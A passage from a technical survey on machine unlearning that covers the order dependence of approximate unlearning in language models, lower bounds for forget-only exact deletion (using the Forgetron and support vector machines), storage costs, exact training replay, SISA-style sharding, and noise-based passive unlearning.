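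They measured forgetting as the fall in the average log probability of refusals, including 20 rephrasings. A higher score means more forgetting. After one pass of gradient ascent through the refusal data, the scores were:

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
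| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The researchers halved the unlearning learning rate for the 13B and 14B models, so those models' scores are not directly comparable with the others. The differences within each row are large. In the 8B model, refusals lost about five times as much log probability when the model learned them first as when it learned them last. In the 14B model that learned refusals last, gradient ascent made refusals slightly more likely.

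Yu and colleagues call this resistance of recently learned data to forgetting the recency effect. In 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three methods, the model that had learned the refusals last also forgot them least. Both exceptions were Qwen models with SimNPO. Side effects also depended on order. After gradient ascent on the 14B model, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by up to 28 percentage points between orders.

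In the one-parameter example, the recency effect occurs because the model that learned the 4 last has the smaller error on it, so its gradient is smaller and it moves away more slowly. This cannot be the whole explanation for language models. Yu and colleagues found pairs of Llama models that began unlearning with nearly identical predictions on both the deleted and the retained data and still diverged, but they did not identify the mechanism.

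Cost limited repeat runs with different random seeds to small models. For the 1.5B Qwen model, the results from four seeds were close during the first few steps and then spread out, so small differences in the later scores may be partly due to chance.

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retained data, change the training process in advance, or have the stronger access that formally certified procedures require. They conclude that a method cannot be local, ignore the training history, and achieve retrain equivalence all at once. Subtraction from discounted sums is consistent with this conclusion because it uses part of the training history, the deleted example's round number.

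### Does each training order have its own target?

One might object that we shouldn't expect models trained in different orders to match after unlearning. If order matters, retraining each model in its own order without the deleted data could also produce different models, so a difference between the unlearned models would not be evidence that unlearning failed.

This objection does not apply to the main experiments. Without the refusal stage, every order becomes instructions, then fictitious authors, then mathematics. The optimizer and learning-rate schedule restart at each stage, so the position of the missing stage makes no difference. All four versions of each model therefore have the same retrained target, apart from random variation. Yu and colleagues never trained that target. All 20 of their trained models, four orders for each of five base models, included the refusal stage. Their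 results show that the versions cannot all match the target, but not which one comes closest or how far the others are from the target.

The objection is stronger against the theorem, which allows the deleted data to be almost any set of examples. If that set is all of B, both orders have the same target, the model trained on A alone. If it is only part of B, the two orders can have different targets. But the distance between those targets is fixed, while the distance between the unlearned models grows without limit, so after enough steps at least one of them must differ from its own target. That may take more steps than anyone would use in practice, since long gradient ascent ruins a model.

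Yu and colleagues ran a smaller, more direct test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three answers to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded answers that comply. They used all six possible orders and then unlearned one of the compliant answers. In two orders, the other compliant answer also became less likely than the refusal, a result they call deep forgetting. In the other four orders, only the unlearned answer became less likely than the refusal.

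Without the unlearned answer, three of the six orders become "refusal, then compliance" and the other three become "compliance, then refusal". The six models therefore have two retrained targets, each shared by three models. In both groups, one model showed deep forgetting and two did not, so different targets cannot explain why only some models showed it. The two models with deep forgetting were the ones that had learned the unlearned answer first.

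## Can exact removal be done from the trained model alone?

Suppose an operator has only the Forgetron's current state, and someone supplies a training example z and asks for its deletion. Whether the operator can work out the state that training without z would have produced depends on what happened when the Forgetron processed z during training.

### Examples that never entered the store

Every version of the Forgetron changes its state only after a mistake. If the model classified z correctly when z arrived, z left the state unchanged, so exact deletion needs no computation.

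Most examples are of this kind. At the error rates that Dekel and colleagues measured for the Perceptron without a budget, an operator could delete about 94 per cent of the MNIST images and 80 per cent of the ADULT records without changing the model. The budgeted versions make more mistakes, so they allow fewer such deletions. With half the Perceptron's memory, the self-tuned Forgetron allowed 91 and 79 per cent, and the basic Forgetron allowed 73 per cent on both datasets.

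These are shares of examples. The share of deletion requests may be lower, because a model is more likely to get an unusual record wrong, and the person behind such a record may have more reason to want it deleted.

The operator also has to know that z belongs to this group. With the unlimited Perceptron, the operator can check the active set, because it still contains every mistake. But an example missing from the Forgetron's active set may be a mistake that the algorithm later evicted. By the end of an average MNIST run with half the memory, about 58,200 images were missing from the self-tuned version's active set, and roughly one in 17 of them had been a mistake. A log with one bit per round would identify these mistakes. For 60,000 images, it would take up 7.5 kilobytes, about as much as ten of the images.

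An operator can delete any number of correctly classified examples at once, since none of them changed the model. But an example that changed nothing in the actual run might have changed the model in a different one. In the stream of turning arrows, the model classified the arrow at 60° correctly only because it had stored the one at 0°. If the 60° arrow's owner asks for deletion first and the 0° arrow's owner asks later, the operator must leave out both arrows when computing the new state. The operator must therefore also delete any copy of the 60° arrow in a training log, although the model never used it.

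### Two streams that end in the same state

In general, a stored example cannot be removed exactly using the state alone. Two streams of two examples each are enough to prove this. Every example is a unit vector in the plane with label +1, and the kernel is the dot product. Both streams begin with the vector at 0°, which is the one to delete. The second vector is at +60° in one stream and −60° in the other.

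| | Stream with +60° | Stream with −60° |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, arrow at 0° | mistake, stored | mistake, stored |
| Round 2, other arrow | correct, not stored | correct, not stored |
| In store after round 2 | 0° | 0° |
| In store if round 1 is empty | +60° | −60° |

In round 2, the score is half the weight of the 0° arrow, which is positive in both streams. The final states are identical, including the arrow's weight and the counters M and Q. A deterministic deletion procedure that receives only the state and the 0° arrow must therefore return the same result for both streams. The correct results differ, so the procedure is wrong for at least one of them.

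The argument holds for every budget and for all three versions of the Forgetron, because neither stream causes an eviction and shrinking never changes the sign of the score. Giving the procedure the deleted arrow's round number doesn't help, since it was round 1 in both streams. The round number was all that was missing for the discounted least-squares sums, but here the missing information is the other arrow, which the algorithm received and discarded.

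The same thing happens with the Gaussian kernel. Because this kernel is always positive, the model classifies the second example correctly and doesn't store it whenever the first two examples have the same label. If the first two MNIST images come from the same group of digits, the state after them doesn't depend on the second image. To delete the first image, the operator would need the second, which the state doesn't contain.

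The two correct answers, the models at +60° and −60°, disagree on two-thirds of all possible arrows, so any single answer disagrees with at least one of them on a third or more. The original model, at 0°, disagrees with each on exactly a third. The safest guess in the worst case is therefore to leave the model as it was, with the deleted arrow still in it.

### What randomness can change

A randomized procedure still has the same input in both cases, so it produces the same distribution over results. If it returns +60° or −60° with equal probability, it is right half the time in each case. No procedure can do better in both cases, because the two probabilities of success add up to at most 1. If the second arrow could have been at any of N different angles within 90° of the first, the worst-case probability of success is at most 1/N.

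Allowing the ε and δ of approximate unlearning does not make such a procedure work either, if the target is the exact retrained state. Regardless of ε, δ must be at least 1/2 for two possible streams and at least 1 − 1/N for N streams.

Random choices during training would help only if they preserved some information about the discarded arrow. The Randomized Budget Perceptron doesn't do this, because it makes no random choices until its store is full.

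Noise can help under the definition that also passes the retrained model through the deletion procedure, with an empty list of requests. In the plane, where the model is a single arrow, the procedure could add random noise to the arrow's two coordinates and answer a deletion request with noise centred on zero. If the noise is large enough, that output looks similar to the retrained model's, which is an arrow of length 1 plus noise. A Rényi divergence of 0.1 at α = 2 requires a standard deviation of about 3.2 in each coordinate. With that much noise, the retrained model would label its own training arrow correctly only 62 per cent of the time, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

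Noise does less damage when each of many examples has only a small effect on the model. For learners that minimize an average loss, Huang and Canonne prove a limit on how many examples a procedure can remove without stored side information. If the expected loss may rise by at most a, the limit is of the order of

n ε a / √(d ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of training examples and d the number of parameters. With n = 60,000, d = 100, ε = 1, a = 0.01 and δ = 1/100,000, this is about 18 examples, leaving out a constant factor. The Forgetron is not a learner of this type, and a single example can determine its whole model.

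### Lower bounds for forget-only unlearning

Radić and colleagues give a general form of the two-stream argument. They call unlearning "forget-only" if the procedure receives the trained model and the examples to delete, but no other training data, logs or saved states. Their central concept is the shared-deletion example, a group of N datasets that contain the same examples to delete and produce the same trained model, but whose retrained models are at least a distance Δ apart.

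Even the median can have this property. The lists −1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, −1, 1, 1 both have a median of 0. Deleting one −1 from each list leaves medians of 0 and 1. The two streams of arrows are another example, with N = 2 and Δ = √3, the distance between the arrows at +60° and −60°.

Radić and colleagues use the same test, with an empty request for the retrained model. A procedure that always returned the same noise would pass it, so they add a condition that an empty request must usually leave a model close to where it was. Let u be the probability that it moves the model by more than some distance r, where r is less than Δ/2, and let γ = (α − 1)/α. For a deterministic learner, the Rényi guarantee ε must then satisfy both

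ε ≥ ln N + (1/γ) ln(1 − u) and ε ≥ (1/γ) ln((N − 1)/N) − ln u.

The proof draws a region of radius r around each of the N retrained models, which are more than 2r apart, so the regions don't overlap. After an empty request, each retrained model stays inside its region with probability at least 1 − u. The deletion procedure has the same output distribution for all N datasets, so if ε were small, that distribution would have to put nearly all its probability in every region. The probabilities of separate regions add up to at most 1, so ε cannot be small.

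For N = 2, α = 2 and u = 0.01, the bound is ε ≥ 3.2. If empty requests must be more reliable, with u = 0.001, it rises to 5.5. The bound does not rule out the noisy procedure for the arrows because that procedure's u is so high. It moves the model by more than 0.86 in about 96 per cent of cases.

The theorem applies to any learner that has a shared-deletion example, and it treats datasets as ordered sequences, so it covers the Forgetron, with the two streams as the example. Radić and colleagues point out that no such bound can hold for every learner, because a learner that encoded its entire dataset in the model could always retrain from that data.

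They apply the theorem to the hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the shortest vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Two datasets both contain the example to delete, the point (0.1, 0) with label +1. The first also contains (0.1, 0.1) with label +1 and (−0.1, −0.1) with label −1. The second also contains (0.1, −0.1) with label +1 and (−0.1, 0.1) with label −1. Training gives w = (10, 0) on both. After the deletion, the correct vectors are (5, 5) for the first dataset and (5, −5) for the second, which are 10 apart. Moving all the points ten times closer to zero increases this distance to 100.

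This distance has no upper limit, so no fixed amount of noise gives a finite ε that holds for all datasets, even for a single deletion. If the machine returns only the direction of w, the distance is at most 2 and this conclusion no longer follows, although the two directions in the example are still at right angles. The support vector machine's result does not depend on the order of the data, so order dependence is not the obstacle here either.

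A broader result covers any learner that minimizes the number of training errors, provided that τ labelled examples are always enough to single out any available classifier. Suppose the training data contains τ + 1 copies of a set that singles out a classifier h₀, plus up to τ examples that single out another classifier. Every classifier except h₀ makes at least one error on each copy, so at least τ + 1 in total, while h₀ makes at most τ. Training therefore returns h₀, whichever other classifier the added examples single out. After the copies are deleted, training returns that other classifier, which can't be determined from h₀ alone. This result doesn't apply to the Forgetron, which doesn't try to minimize training errors.

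These results depend on what the "trained model" includes. Least squares allowed exact subtraction earlier because the learner kept its sums, but Radić and colleagues show that the fitted coefficients alone are not enough. In ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients, a category with equal numbers of +1 and −1 examples has a coefficient of zero, however many examples there are. If the penalty is 1 and a +1 is deleted, the new coefficient should be −1/2 if there was originally one pair, −1/4 if there were two and −1/6 if there were three. A stored count of the examples would be enough to determine which value is correct.

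### How much the operator would have to store

To measure how much information must survive training for exact deletion to be possible, Radić and colleagues count the bits that the stored model reveals about the dataset. One of their cases is a threshold learner trained on n points on a scale from 1 to N, with negative labels on the left and positive labels on the right. It returns the position of the leftmost positive point.

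They divide the scale's N positions into n equal sections and put one training point at random in each. The learner's output reveals where one point lies in its section, which is log(N/n) bits of information. Deleting the leftmost positive point moves the threshold to the next one, deleting the two leftmost moves it to the one after that, and so on, so each deletion reveals another point's position. To serve every request for up to m deletions exactly, where m is at most n/2, the model must therefore contain at least m·log(N/n) bits. With 1,000 points and 1,024 positions per section, ordinary training keeps 10 bits, while a model that can serve up to 100 deletions must contain at least 1,000. Approximate unlearning needs fewer bits, and how many fewer depends on the permitted error.

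The reasoning about the threshold learner also applies to a Forgetron trained on a stream of arrows. Suppose every arrow has label +1 and points within 45° of 0°, so that any two are less than 90° apart. The Forgetron stores the first arrow and classifies all the others correctly. If the first arrow were left out of the stream, it would store the second instead, and if the first two were left out, it would store the third.

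An operator who could serve every deletion request exactly could recover the whole stream by deleting arrows in order. The state contains arrow 1. Deleting arrow 1 produces arrow 2, deleting arrows 1 and 2 from the original state produces arrow 3, and so on. The operator's stored data must therefore contain every arrow. For 1,000 arrows with 1,024 possible directions each, that is 10,000 bits, compared with 10 for the one arrow in the active set. Increasing the budget B makes no difference, because the Forgetron would still store only one arrow.

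If the operator has to be ready for only one deletion, two arrows are enough in this stream, but other streams require more. Suppose a stream contains two arrows, less than 90° apart, in each of B planes at right angles to one another. The algorithm stores the first arrow from each plane and discards its partner. Deleting any stored arrow would bring its partner into the store. Because the operator doesn't know in advance which deletion will be requested, they need to keep all B partners, which doubles the number of stored examples.

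### Choosing a learner that needs less storage

The choice of learner can greatly affect how much storage exact deletion needs, even when the set of possible classifiers stays the same. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, show that a threshold learner can support exact deletion with very little storage. One such learner uses binary search, trying the middle threshold first, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It returns the first threshold that fits all the data and records how many examples each earlier threshold got wrong.

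With seven possible thresholds, the search starts at 4 and then tries 2 or 6. Suppose 4 gets one example wrong and 6 gets none wrong, so the learner returns 6. Deleting that example lowers the error count for 4 to zero, so the learner then returns 4, as retraining would. For a million thresholds, about 20 error counts are enough to handle any number of deletions.

This doesn't work for every task. Ghazi and colleagues show that for classifiers that label exactly one position positive and all others negative, any exact method needs storage proportional to the number of positions. They assume one round of training followed by one deletion request of any size, and a learner that always minimizes training errors, so this bound does not cover the Forgetron.

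Their alternative is to let users store the missing information. After training, each user receives a small encrypted ticket and returns it with any deletion request. With eight examples, the ticket for example 5 contains summaries of examples 1 to 4, of example 6, and of examples 7 and 8. Merging these gives a summary of everything except example 5. The method requires summaries that do not depend on the order of the examples and can be merged without the original data. The Forgetron does not allow such simple merging, because each of its updates depends on the model left by earlier updates.

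### The storage bound for linear classifiers

In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on storage. Their main task is to say, after any number of deletions, whether any classifier in a given set labels all the remaining examples correctly. This requires an operator to store a number of bits at least proportional to the smaller of n and the set's eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never settle the next one. The dimension is infinite for linear classifiers, so their storage must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof resembles the recovery of the arrows, in that they hide a secret in the dataset and show that the answers to deletion requests reveal it.

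Lu and colleagues say the result proves that exact unlearning of linear classifiers "must store the entire dataset". This slightly overstates the theorem, which requires storage proportional to the number of examples but not necessarily every detail of each one. The bound also holds for approximate unlearning, but it applies only if the operator must be ready for any number of deletions.

For a single deletion, a linear classifier in d dimensions needs far less storage. If the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right, they stay separable after any deletion. If they are not, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that there are at most d + 2 examples whose individual removal would make them separable. The operator can store just those examples, at most 12 in ten dimensions, however large the dataset. The storage needed grows roughly as dᵏ for up to k deletions.

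These theorems do not apply directly to the Forgetron, because it neither tests whether data are separable nor searches for the classifier with the fewest training errors. The stream of arrows within 45° of 0° gives the Forgetron a storage bound of the same order for unlimited deletions. Lu and colleagues avoid the bound for linear classifiers by using a weaker definition of unlearning. To meet the exact definition for any Forgetron stream, an operator can keep the recorded examples and replay them without z.

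## What does replaying the training history require and cost?

Replay means rerunning training from a saved state that predates the deleted example, without that example. For a Forgetron, the operator needs the recorded examples in their original order. If the deleted example z arrived in round u, the procedure has four steps:

1. Load the state from the start of round u or any earlier round. The empty state before round 1 always qualifies.
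2. Run the algorithm on every recorded example from that round on, leaving out z.
3. Replace the current state with the result, along with any states saved after z arrived.
4. Delete z from the record.

The record must include the examples that the model classified correctly, because the model may misclassify them once z is gone, as happened with the 60° arrow in the stream of turning arrows. If the operator had recorded only the full run's mistakes, at 0°, 120° and 240°, the replay would end after six rounds with the arrow at 240° in store instead of the correct one at 300°.

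The replay must also do its arithmetic the same way as the original run. Computers round each sum, so adding the same kernel values in a different order can change the last digits of a score. If the score is very close to zero, this can turn a correct prediction into a mistake.

### The cost for a stream of 60,000 examples

Suppose the stream has 60,000 examples, the budget is 1,000 and z is a random example that the model got wrong. On average z is halfway through the stream, so the replay covers about 30,000 rounds. Each round takes up to 1,000 kernel evaluations, so the replay takes up to about 30 million. With the Gaussian kernel and images of 784 pixels, this is about 70 billion additions and multiplications, which would take a laptop roughly a minute.

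Most deletion requests need no replay, because most examples never changed the state. At the self-tuned Forgetron's error rate of 11.25 per cent on MNIST, with a budget of about 900 images, deleting a random example takes about 3,400 rounds of replay on average. But the replay gets longer as more rounds pass after z arrives, so a classifier that runs for years needs ever longer replays to remove its oldest examples.

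A log of each mistake's round number and shrinking factor is enough to rebuild the basic version's active set and weights at the start of any round, so the operator doesn't have to save complete states. The self-tuned version also needs the value of its counter Q after each mistake. At 20 bytes per mistake, this log would take up about 135 kilobytes for the MNIST run, while the images take up 47 megabytes.

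### Stopping early

If the replay and the original run have the same state at the start of a round, all their later states will also match, so the operator can stop the replay.

In the basic version, a replay can stop early only after B further mistakes, because z has to leave the store first. With B = 1,000 and a 5 per cent error rate, that takes about 20,000 rounds. If every replay stopped at the first opportunity, the average length for the 60,000-example stream would fall from 30,000 rounds to about 16,700.

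Nothing guarantees such a match. The two runs never merge on the turning arrows, so the replay has to continue to the end of the record. In the self-tuned version, the replay can also have to continue after the stored examples and weights agree, because the counters may still differ.

### The price of keeping the stream

Keeping a full record of the training history means that total memory use is no longer bounded. The Forgetron in this example stores 1,000 examples, but the record holds 60,000 and grows by one each round. The operator could keep the record on a server and the classifier on a phone, where predictions would still be fast, but the phone would then have to send every example to the server.

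The record also keeps everyone's data in case somebody asks for deletion. Assuming one example per person, the operator holds data on all 60,000 people, including those whose examples the algorithm evicted long ago or never stored, rather than on at most 1,000 at a time. A thief who copied the record would get 60 times as much personal data as one who copied the model. The operator may also struggle to justify refusing an erasure request under the GDPR if it keeps old examples only to handle other people's requests, because the examples are no longer needed for their original purpose.

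### Replaying a language model's training

Abdullah X tested exact replay on neural networks. The training examples alone are not enough to replay their training, because training a language model also depends on random numbers, a learning rate that changes over time, and how the examples are grouped into batches.

The system therefore writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch, a small group of examples processed together. The record contains the random seed, learning rate, training step number, microbatch size, an end-of-step marker, and error-detection codes. A separate file lists the examples' identifiers in order. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and this file took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its optimizer. The training texts are stored separately.

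Exact replay requires the software to reset its random number generators at every microbatch and use only deterministic operations. The graphics processor, software versions and number format must also stay the same. Abdullah X adds up the errors on the examples in a batch instead of averaging them. With an average, removing one example would change the divisor and rescale the other examples' contributions.

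During replay, a dummy text with zero weight replaces each deleted example. The replay data store no longer contains the deleted texts, but the log still contains their identifiers. Abdullah X warns that an identifier can itself be personal information and suggests replacing it with a coded marker.

The tests used three models. Two were from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and were trained further on Wikipedia text. The third, Llama 3.2 1B, was trained on questions about fictitious authors. In every test, the replay matched a separate reference run bit for bit, in both the model and the optimizer. For the larger Pythia model, all 2,775,208,960 values were identical after 1,013 of 20,256 examples were removed. The reference run and the replay shared most of their code, so a mistake in it could have affected both in the same way.

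On the smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X compared this procedure with two alternatives. One left each deleted text out of its microbatch without a dummy, and the other closed the gaps and regrouped the remaining texts. The last two columns give the distance between each alternative's parameters and those of the reference run:

| Deleted examples | Share of steps replayed | Dummy texts | No dummy texts | Regrouped |
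|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in training | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80.3% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in training | 40.8% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

Leaving out the dummy texts changed the result, even though every remaining text stayed in its original microbatch, because the batches then had a different shape. All three procedures trained on the same remaining texts, so the distances do not mean that the alternatives removed the examples less thoroughly.

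### How much of the run must be repeated

If the deleted examples are scattered at random, a replay soon covers nearly the whole run. Suppose training passes through the data once and m random examples have to go. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches, which have the same length on average. Only the stretch before the earliest deleted example can stay, so the expected share to replay is about

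m/(m + 1).

The expected share of the training history to replay is 50 per cent for one deletion, 95 per cent for 20 and 99.9 per cent for 1,013. These figures apply if the operator has a saved state from just before the earliest deleted example. If the nearest saved state is older, the replay is longer.

Training that passes through the data several times requires more replay. With five passes, as in the Llama test, every example appears in the first fifth of the run, so deleting even one requires replaying about 90 per cent of the run.

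The Forgetron needs less replay than the formula gives because only its mistakes count towards m. At an error rate of 11.25 per cent, 20 random requests include two or three mistakes on average. If mistakes are spread evenly over the stream, the expected replay share is about 61 per cent instead of 95 per cent.

The measured times for the language models agree with the formula. Removing the 1,013 random examples from the larger Pythia model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training run. For Llama, the times were 1,715 and 1,723 seconds. The smaller Pythia model took 311 seconds, compared with 370 originally, but a replay with nothing deleted took 320, so the deletion accounted for little of the difference.

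Abdullah X presents the results as evidence that exact replay is possible at this scale, without claiming that it needs few resources. Each test ran on a single processor and handled only one request. The tests also covered further training of existing models. An operator cannot apply the method to a model trained without the log that replay needs.

### Splitting the data to shorten the replay

A replay is shorter if each example can affect only part of the system. SISA, a method from Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so deleting an example requires retraining only the model for its shard.

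SISA also divides each of its S shards into R slices. Training starts with the first slice, then uses the first two, and so on, and the operator saves the model before adding each slice. If the deleted example is in the last slice, the operator repeats only the last stage. This best case is (R + 1)S/2 times as fast as full retraining, or 510 times with 20 shards and 50 slices. For an example in a random slice, the operator must repeat about two-thirds of the shard's training on average, which reduces the speedup to about 30 times.

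The measured gains were much smaller because they were for groups of requests. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues report speed-ups of 4.63 times for eight requests on shopping records, 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight random examples fall into about seven of the 20 shards, 18 into about 12, and 39 into about 17. With 60 requests, three times the number of shards, only about one shard remains untouched, and Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about this point.

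Each model also learns from less data. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the two easier tasks, but on ImageNet the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model that had already learned a related task reduced the loss to about two points. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), using fewer shards reduces overall training and storage but increases the computation needed for each deletion.

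The same idea would work for the Forgetron. An operator could divide 60,000 examples among ten Forgetrons with a budget of 100 each. Removing a random mistake would then mean replaying about 3,000 rounds of up to 100 kernel evaluations each, a hundredth of the 30 million for a single Forgetron. Each Forgetron would have to update on its own mistakes, not those of the combined vote, or an example in one shard could affect all the others. The guarantee would also be weaker. With a budget of 100, the mistake bound covers competitors with a norm of up to about 1.17, compared with 3.0 for a budget of 1,000, and it applies to each Forgetron separately.

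Several later systems try to make SISA more efficient. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) addresses the worst case, in which deletion requests hit the first slice of every shard and all the models need retraining from scratch. Its system keeps a pretrained model fixed and trains small add-on layers, one for each slice. The layer for slice 3, for example, learns from slices 1 to 3. If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the operator switches off that layer and all later ones, and the system keeps running without immediate retraining.

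They also train copies on different orders of the slices. With the orders 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1, a deletion from slice 1 makes the first copy useless, but the third keeps what it learned from slices 2 and 3. Neither the deleted example nor the other examples in slice 1 influence that copy, so the result differs from training on all the remaining data.

In *IDSISA* (November 2026), Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues tried to put examples in the same shard if people are likely to delete them together. They report that a typical request to delete a group of examples affects eight or nine of ten shards when examples are assigned randomly, and two to five with their grouping. To recover accuracy, they let a retrained model learn from the predictions of the unaffected models.

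This exchange weakens the isolation that SISA depends on. If model A helps retrain model B and someone later deletes an example from A's shard, B may also contain traces of that example. Deeraj S K and colleagues prove that the operator can restore the guarantee by retraining every model the affected one has taught, directly or through others.

The benefit is hard to see in their timings, which differ from SISA's by −6.7 to +6.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a deletion took 81.2 minutes, longer than the 66.1 minutes it took to train all ten models initially. The grouping also depends on a preliminary model trained on the full dataset, so a deleted example can still affect which shard the others are in. They describe a more private way of grouping but did not use it in their experiments.

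Some systems give each data owner a separate component. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) built language models with up to 37 billion parameters from separately trained modules called experts. Each owner trains an expert on private data alongside a fixed public model, and a router decides which experts process each piece of text. Removing an expert and its router entry removes the owner's whole dataset without retraining. The owner would still have to retrain the expert to remove a single document.

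### Designs that make replay less likely

The Forgetron's mistake bound also limits how often a random deletion needs a replay. With a budget of at least 380 and a competitor of norm 2 that has no hinge loss, the bound allows at most eight mistakes. In a stream of 60,000 examples, the operator could therefore delete any one of at least 59,992 without a replay. Deleting any of the others always requires one.

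*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Yin, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) takes a different approach that limits the probability for every example. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without sending their data to a server. The clients here use zeroth-order optimization, which tests how small random changes to the model affect its errors instead of computing gradients. Each change can be stored as a random seed and a number, so the training history takes up little space.

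In every round, the server picks m of the M clients at random. Each chosen client takes several training steps, and in each step it uses b random examples from the n it holds. The probability that a step uses z is therefore (m/M)(b/n), and the probability that z affects a run of T steps is at most

Tmb/(Mn).

If training never used z, the operator deletes z and keeps the model. Otherwise, the operator restarts training from the first step that used z, with new random choices. Yin and colleagues prove that the model and all saved information then have the same distribution as after retraining.

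The formula gives little assurance at the tested settings. The CIFAR-10 test used 100 clients with about 500 images each, 10 clients per round, 32 images per step and 3,000 steps. At these settings the formula gives an upper bound of 19.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Each client would need 192,000 images to bring the bound down to 5 per cent. With 500, an image first enters training after about 21 of the 300 rounds on average, so a request to remove it at the end of training still requires replaying most of the run.

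Their second method adds random noise to each update, so a recorded update may be usable even if z contributed to it. The operator replaces z with another example and calculates how much more or less likely the recorded value becomes. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the replacement moves the average update from 0 to 0.1. A recorded value of 1 becomes more likely, so the operator keeps it. A value of −1 becomes only 0.9 times as likely, so the operator keeps it with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise replaces it with its mirror image around 0.05, which is 1.1. The resulting values have exactly the distribution that training without z would have given. In this example, 4 per cent of updates change, and the operator needs to replay training only after the first change.

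On CIFAR-10, the version without noise took 2.2 per cent less total time than retraining after each request, and the version with noise took 12.4 per cent less. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the reductions were 22.5 and 56.1 per cent respectively. The CIFAR-10 models were poor, with an accuracy of about 20 per cent compared with 10 per cent for guessing, but competing zeroth-order methods did no better. On the Llama model, the stronger of two noise levels lowered its answer-quality score from 48.8 to 46.6.

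The proofs do not cover adaptive deletion requests, such as those people make because of the model's answers. Replaying a Forgetron's training is exact for those requests too.

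## Can fading influence count as approximate unlearning?

Replaying a training history gives the exact result, but the operator has to keep the history and repeat the work. Some learners allow a less demanding method if an approximate result is enough. The run with the deleted example z and the run without it process the same examples after z. With a suitable update rule, each of these later examples brings the two models closer together. When a deletion request arrives, the operator adds enough random noise to hide the remaining gap. Hu and colleagues call this passive unlearning, because nothing steers the model towards the retrained one.

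### From a shrinking gap to a guarantee

The model here is a list of d numbers, and the method places three conditions on the learner:

1. Each new model depends only on the previous model and the current example.
2. When two models process the same example, the distance between them becomes at most γ times what it was, where γ is no more than 1. If γ is below 1, the update rule is a contraction.
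3. The example in round t moves the model by at most Δₜ, whatever the model was before.

Suppose z arrived in round u and its owner asks for deletion ℓ rounds later. The two runs are identical until round u, when the full run moves by at most Δᵤ and the other stays where it is. Each later round multiplies the gap by at most γ, so the gap is at most γ^ℓ Δᵤ when the request arrives. For the i-th deletion, the operator adds Gaussian noise to each of the d numbers, with standard deviation

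σᵢ = γ^ℓ Δᵤ √(i^ω ω / (2(ω − 1)ε)).

The constant ω can be any number above 1. Hu and colleagues mostly use 1.2, which simplifies the formula to γ^ℓ Δᵤ √(3i^1.2/ε). If the run without z receives the same amount of noise, the Rényi divergence between the two runs is at most αε for every α.

The factor i^ω divides the permitted divergence among the deletion requests. With ω = 1.2, the first deletion uses a sixth of it and each later one uses less, so the total stays within the limit however many requests arrive. Later deletions need more noise because their shares are smaller. For the same remaining gap, the hundredth deletion needs about 16 times as much noise as the first.

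The operator adds the noise to the model itself, and training continues from the noisy model. Everything the learner outputs afterwards depends only on that model and the other examples, so it can reveal no more about z than the noisy model does. The operator needs only γ, Δᵤ and the round in which z arrived, not the training data or even z.

For gradient descent, γ depends on the curvature of the loss. A loss is β-smooth if its curvature is never more than β, and μ-strongly convex if its curvature is never less than μ. With a step size of 2/(β + μ),

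γ = (β/μ − 1)/(β/μ + 1).

If β/μ is 9, γ is 0.8. The table shows how the gap and the noise fall for a first deletion with Δᵤ = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Rounds since the example | Largest possible gap | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 0.0115 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

After 20 rounds, 1.2 per cent of the gap remains. Under the (ε, δ) definition of approximate unlearning, this guarantee has an ε of about 0.69 and a δ of 1/100,000, so hardly any outcome is more than twice as likely under one run as under the other.

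A request that arrives immediately is much harder to serve because it needs noise 17 times the largest effect z could have had. The operator could wait 20 rounds, but would meanwhile be using a model that still contains the example's influence. The wait depends on the loss. If β/μ is 99, γ is 0.98 and the same fading takes 221 rounds.

### What the noise does to accuracy

Hu and colleagues measure accuracy by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. After each deletion, they choose the best fixed model again without the deleted examples.

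If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, γ is 1 and the gap may never shrink. With a step size of D/(L√t), the expected regret after T rounds and k deletions is at most

3DL√T + 2k²L²/κ + (3DLdk^1.7/2ε) √(Σ τᵢ/uᵢ²),

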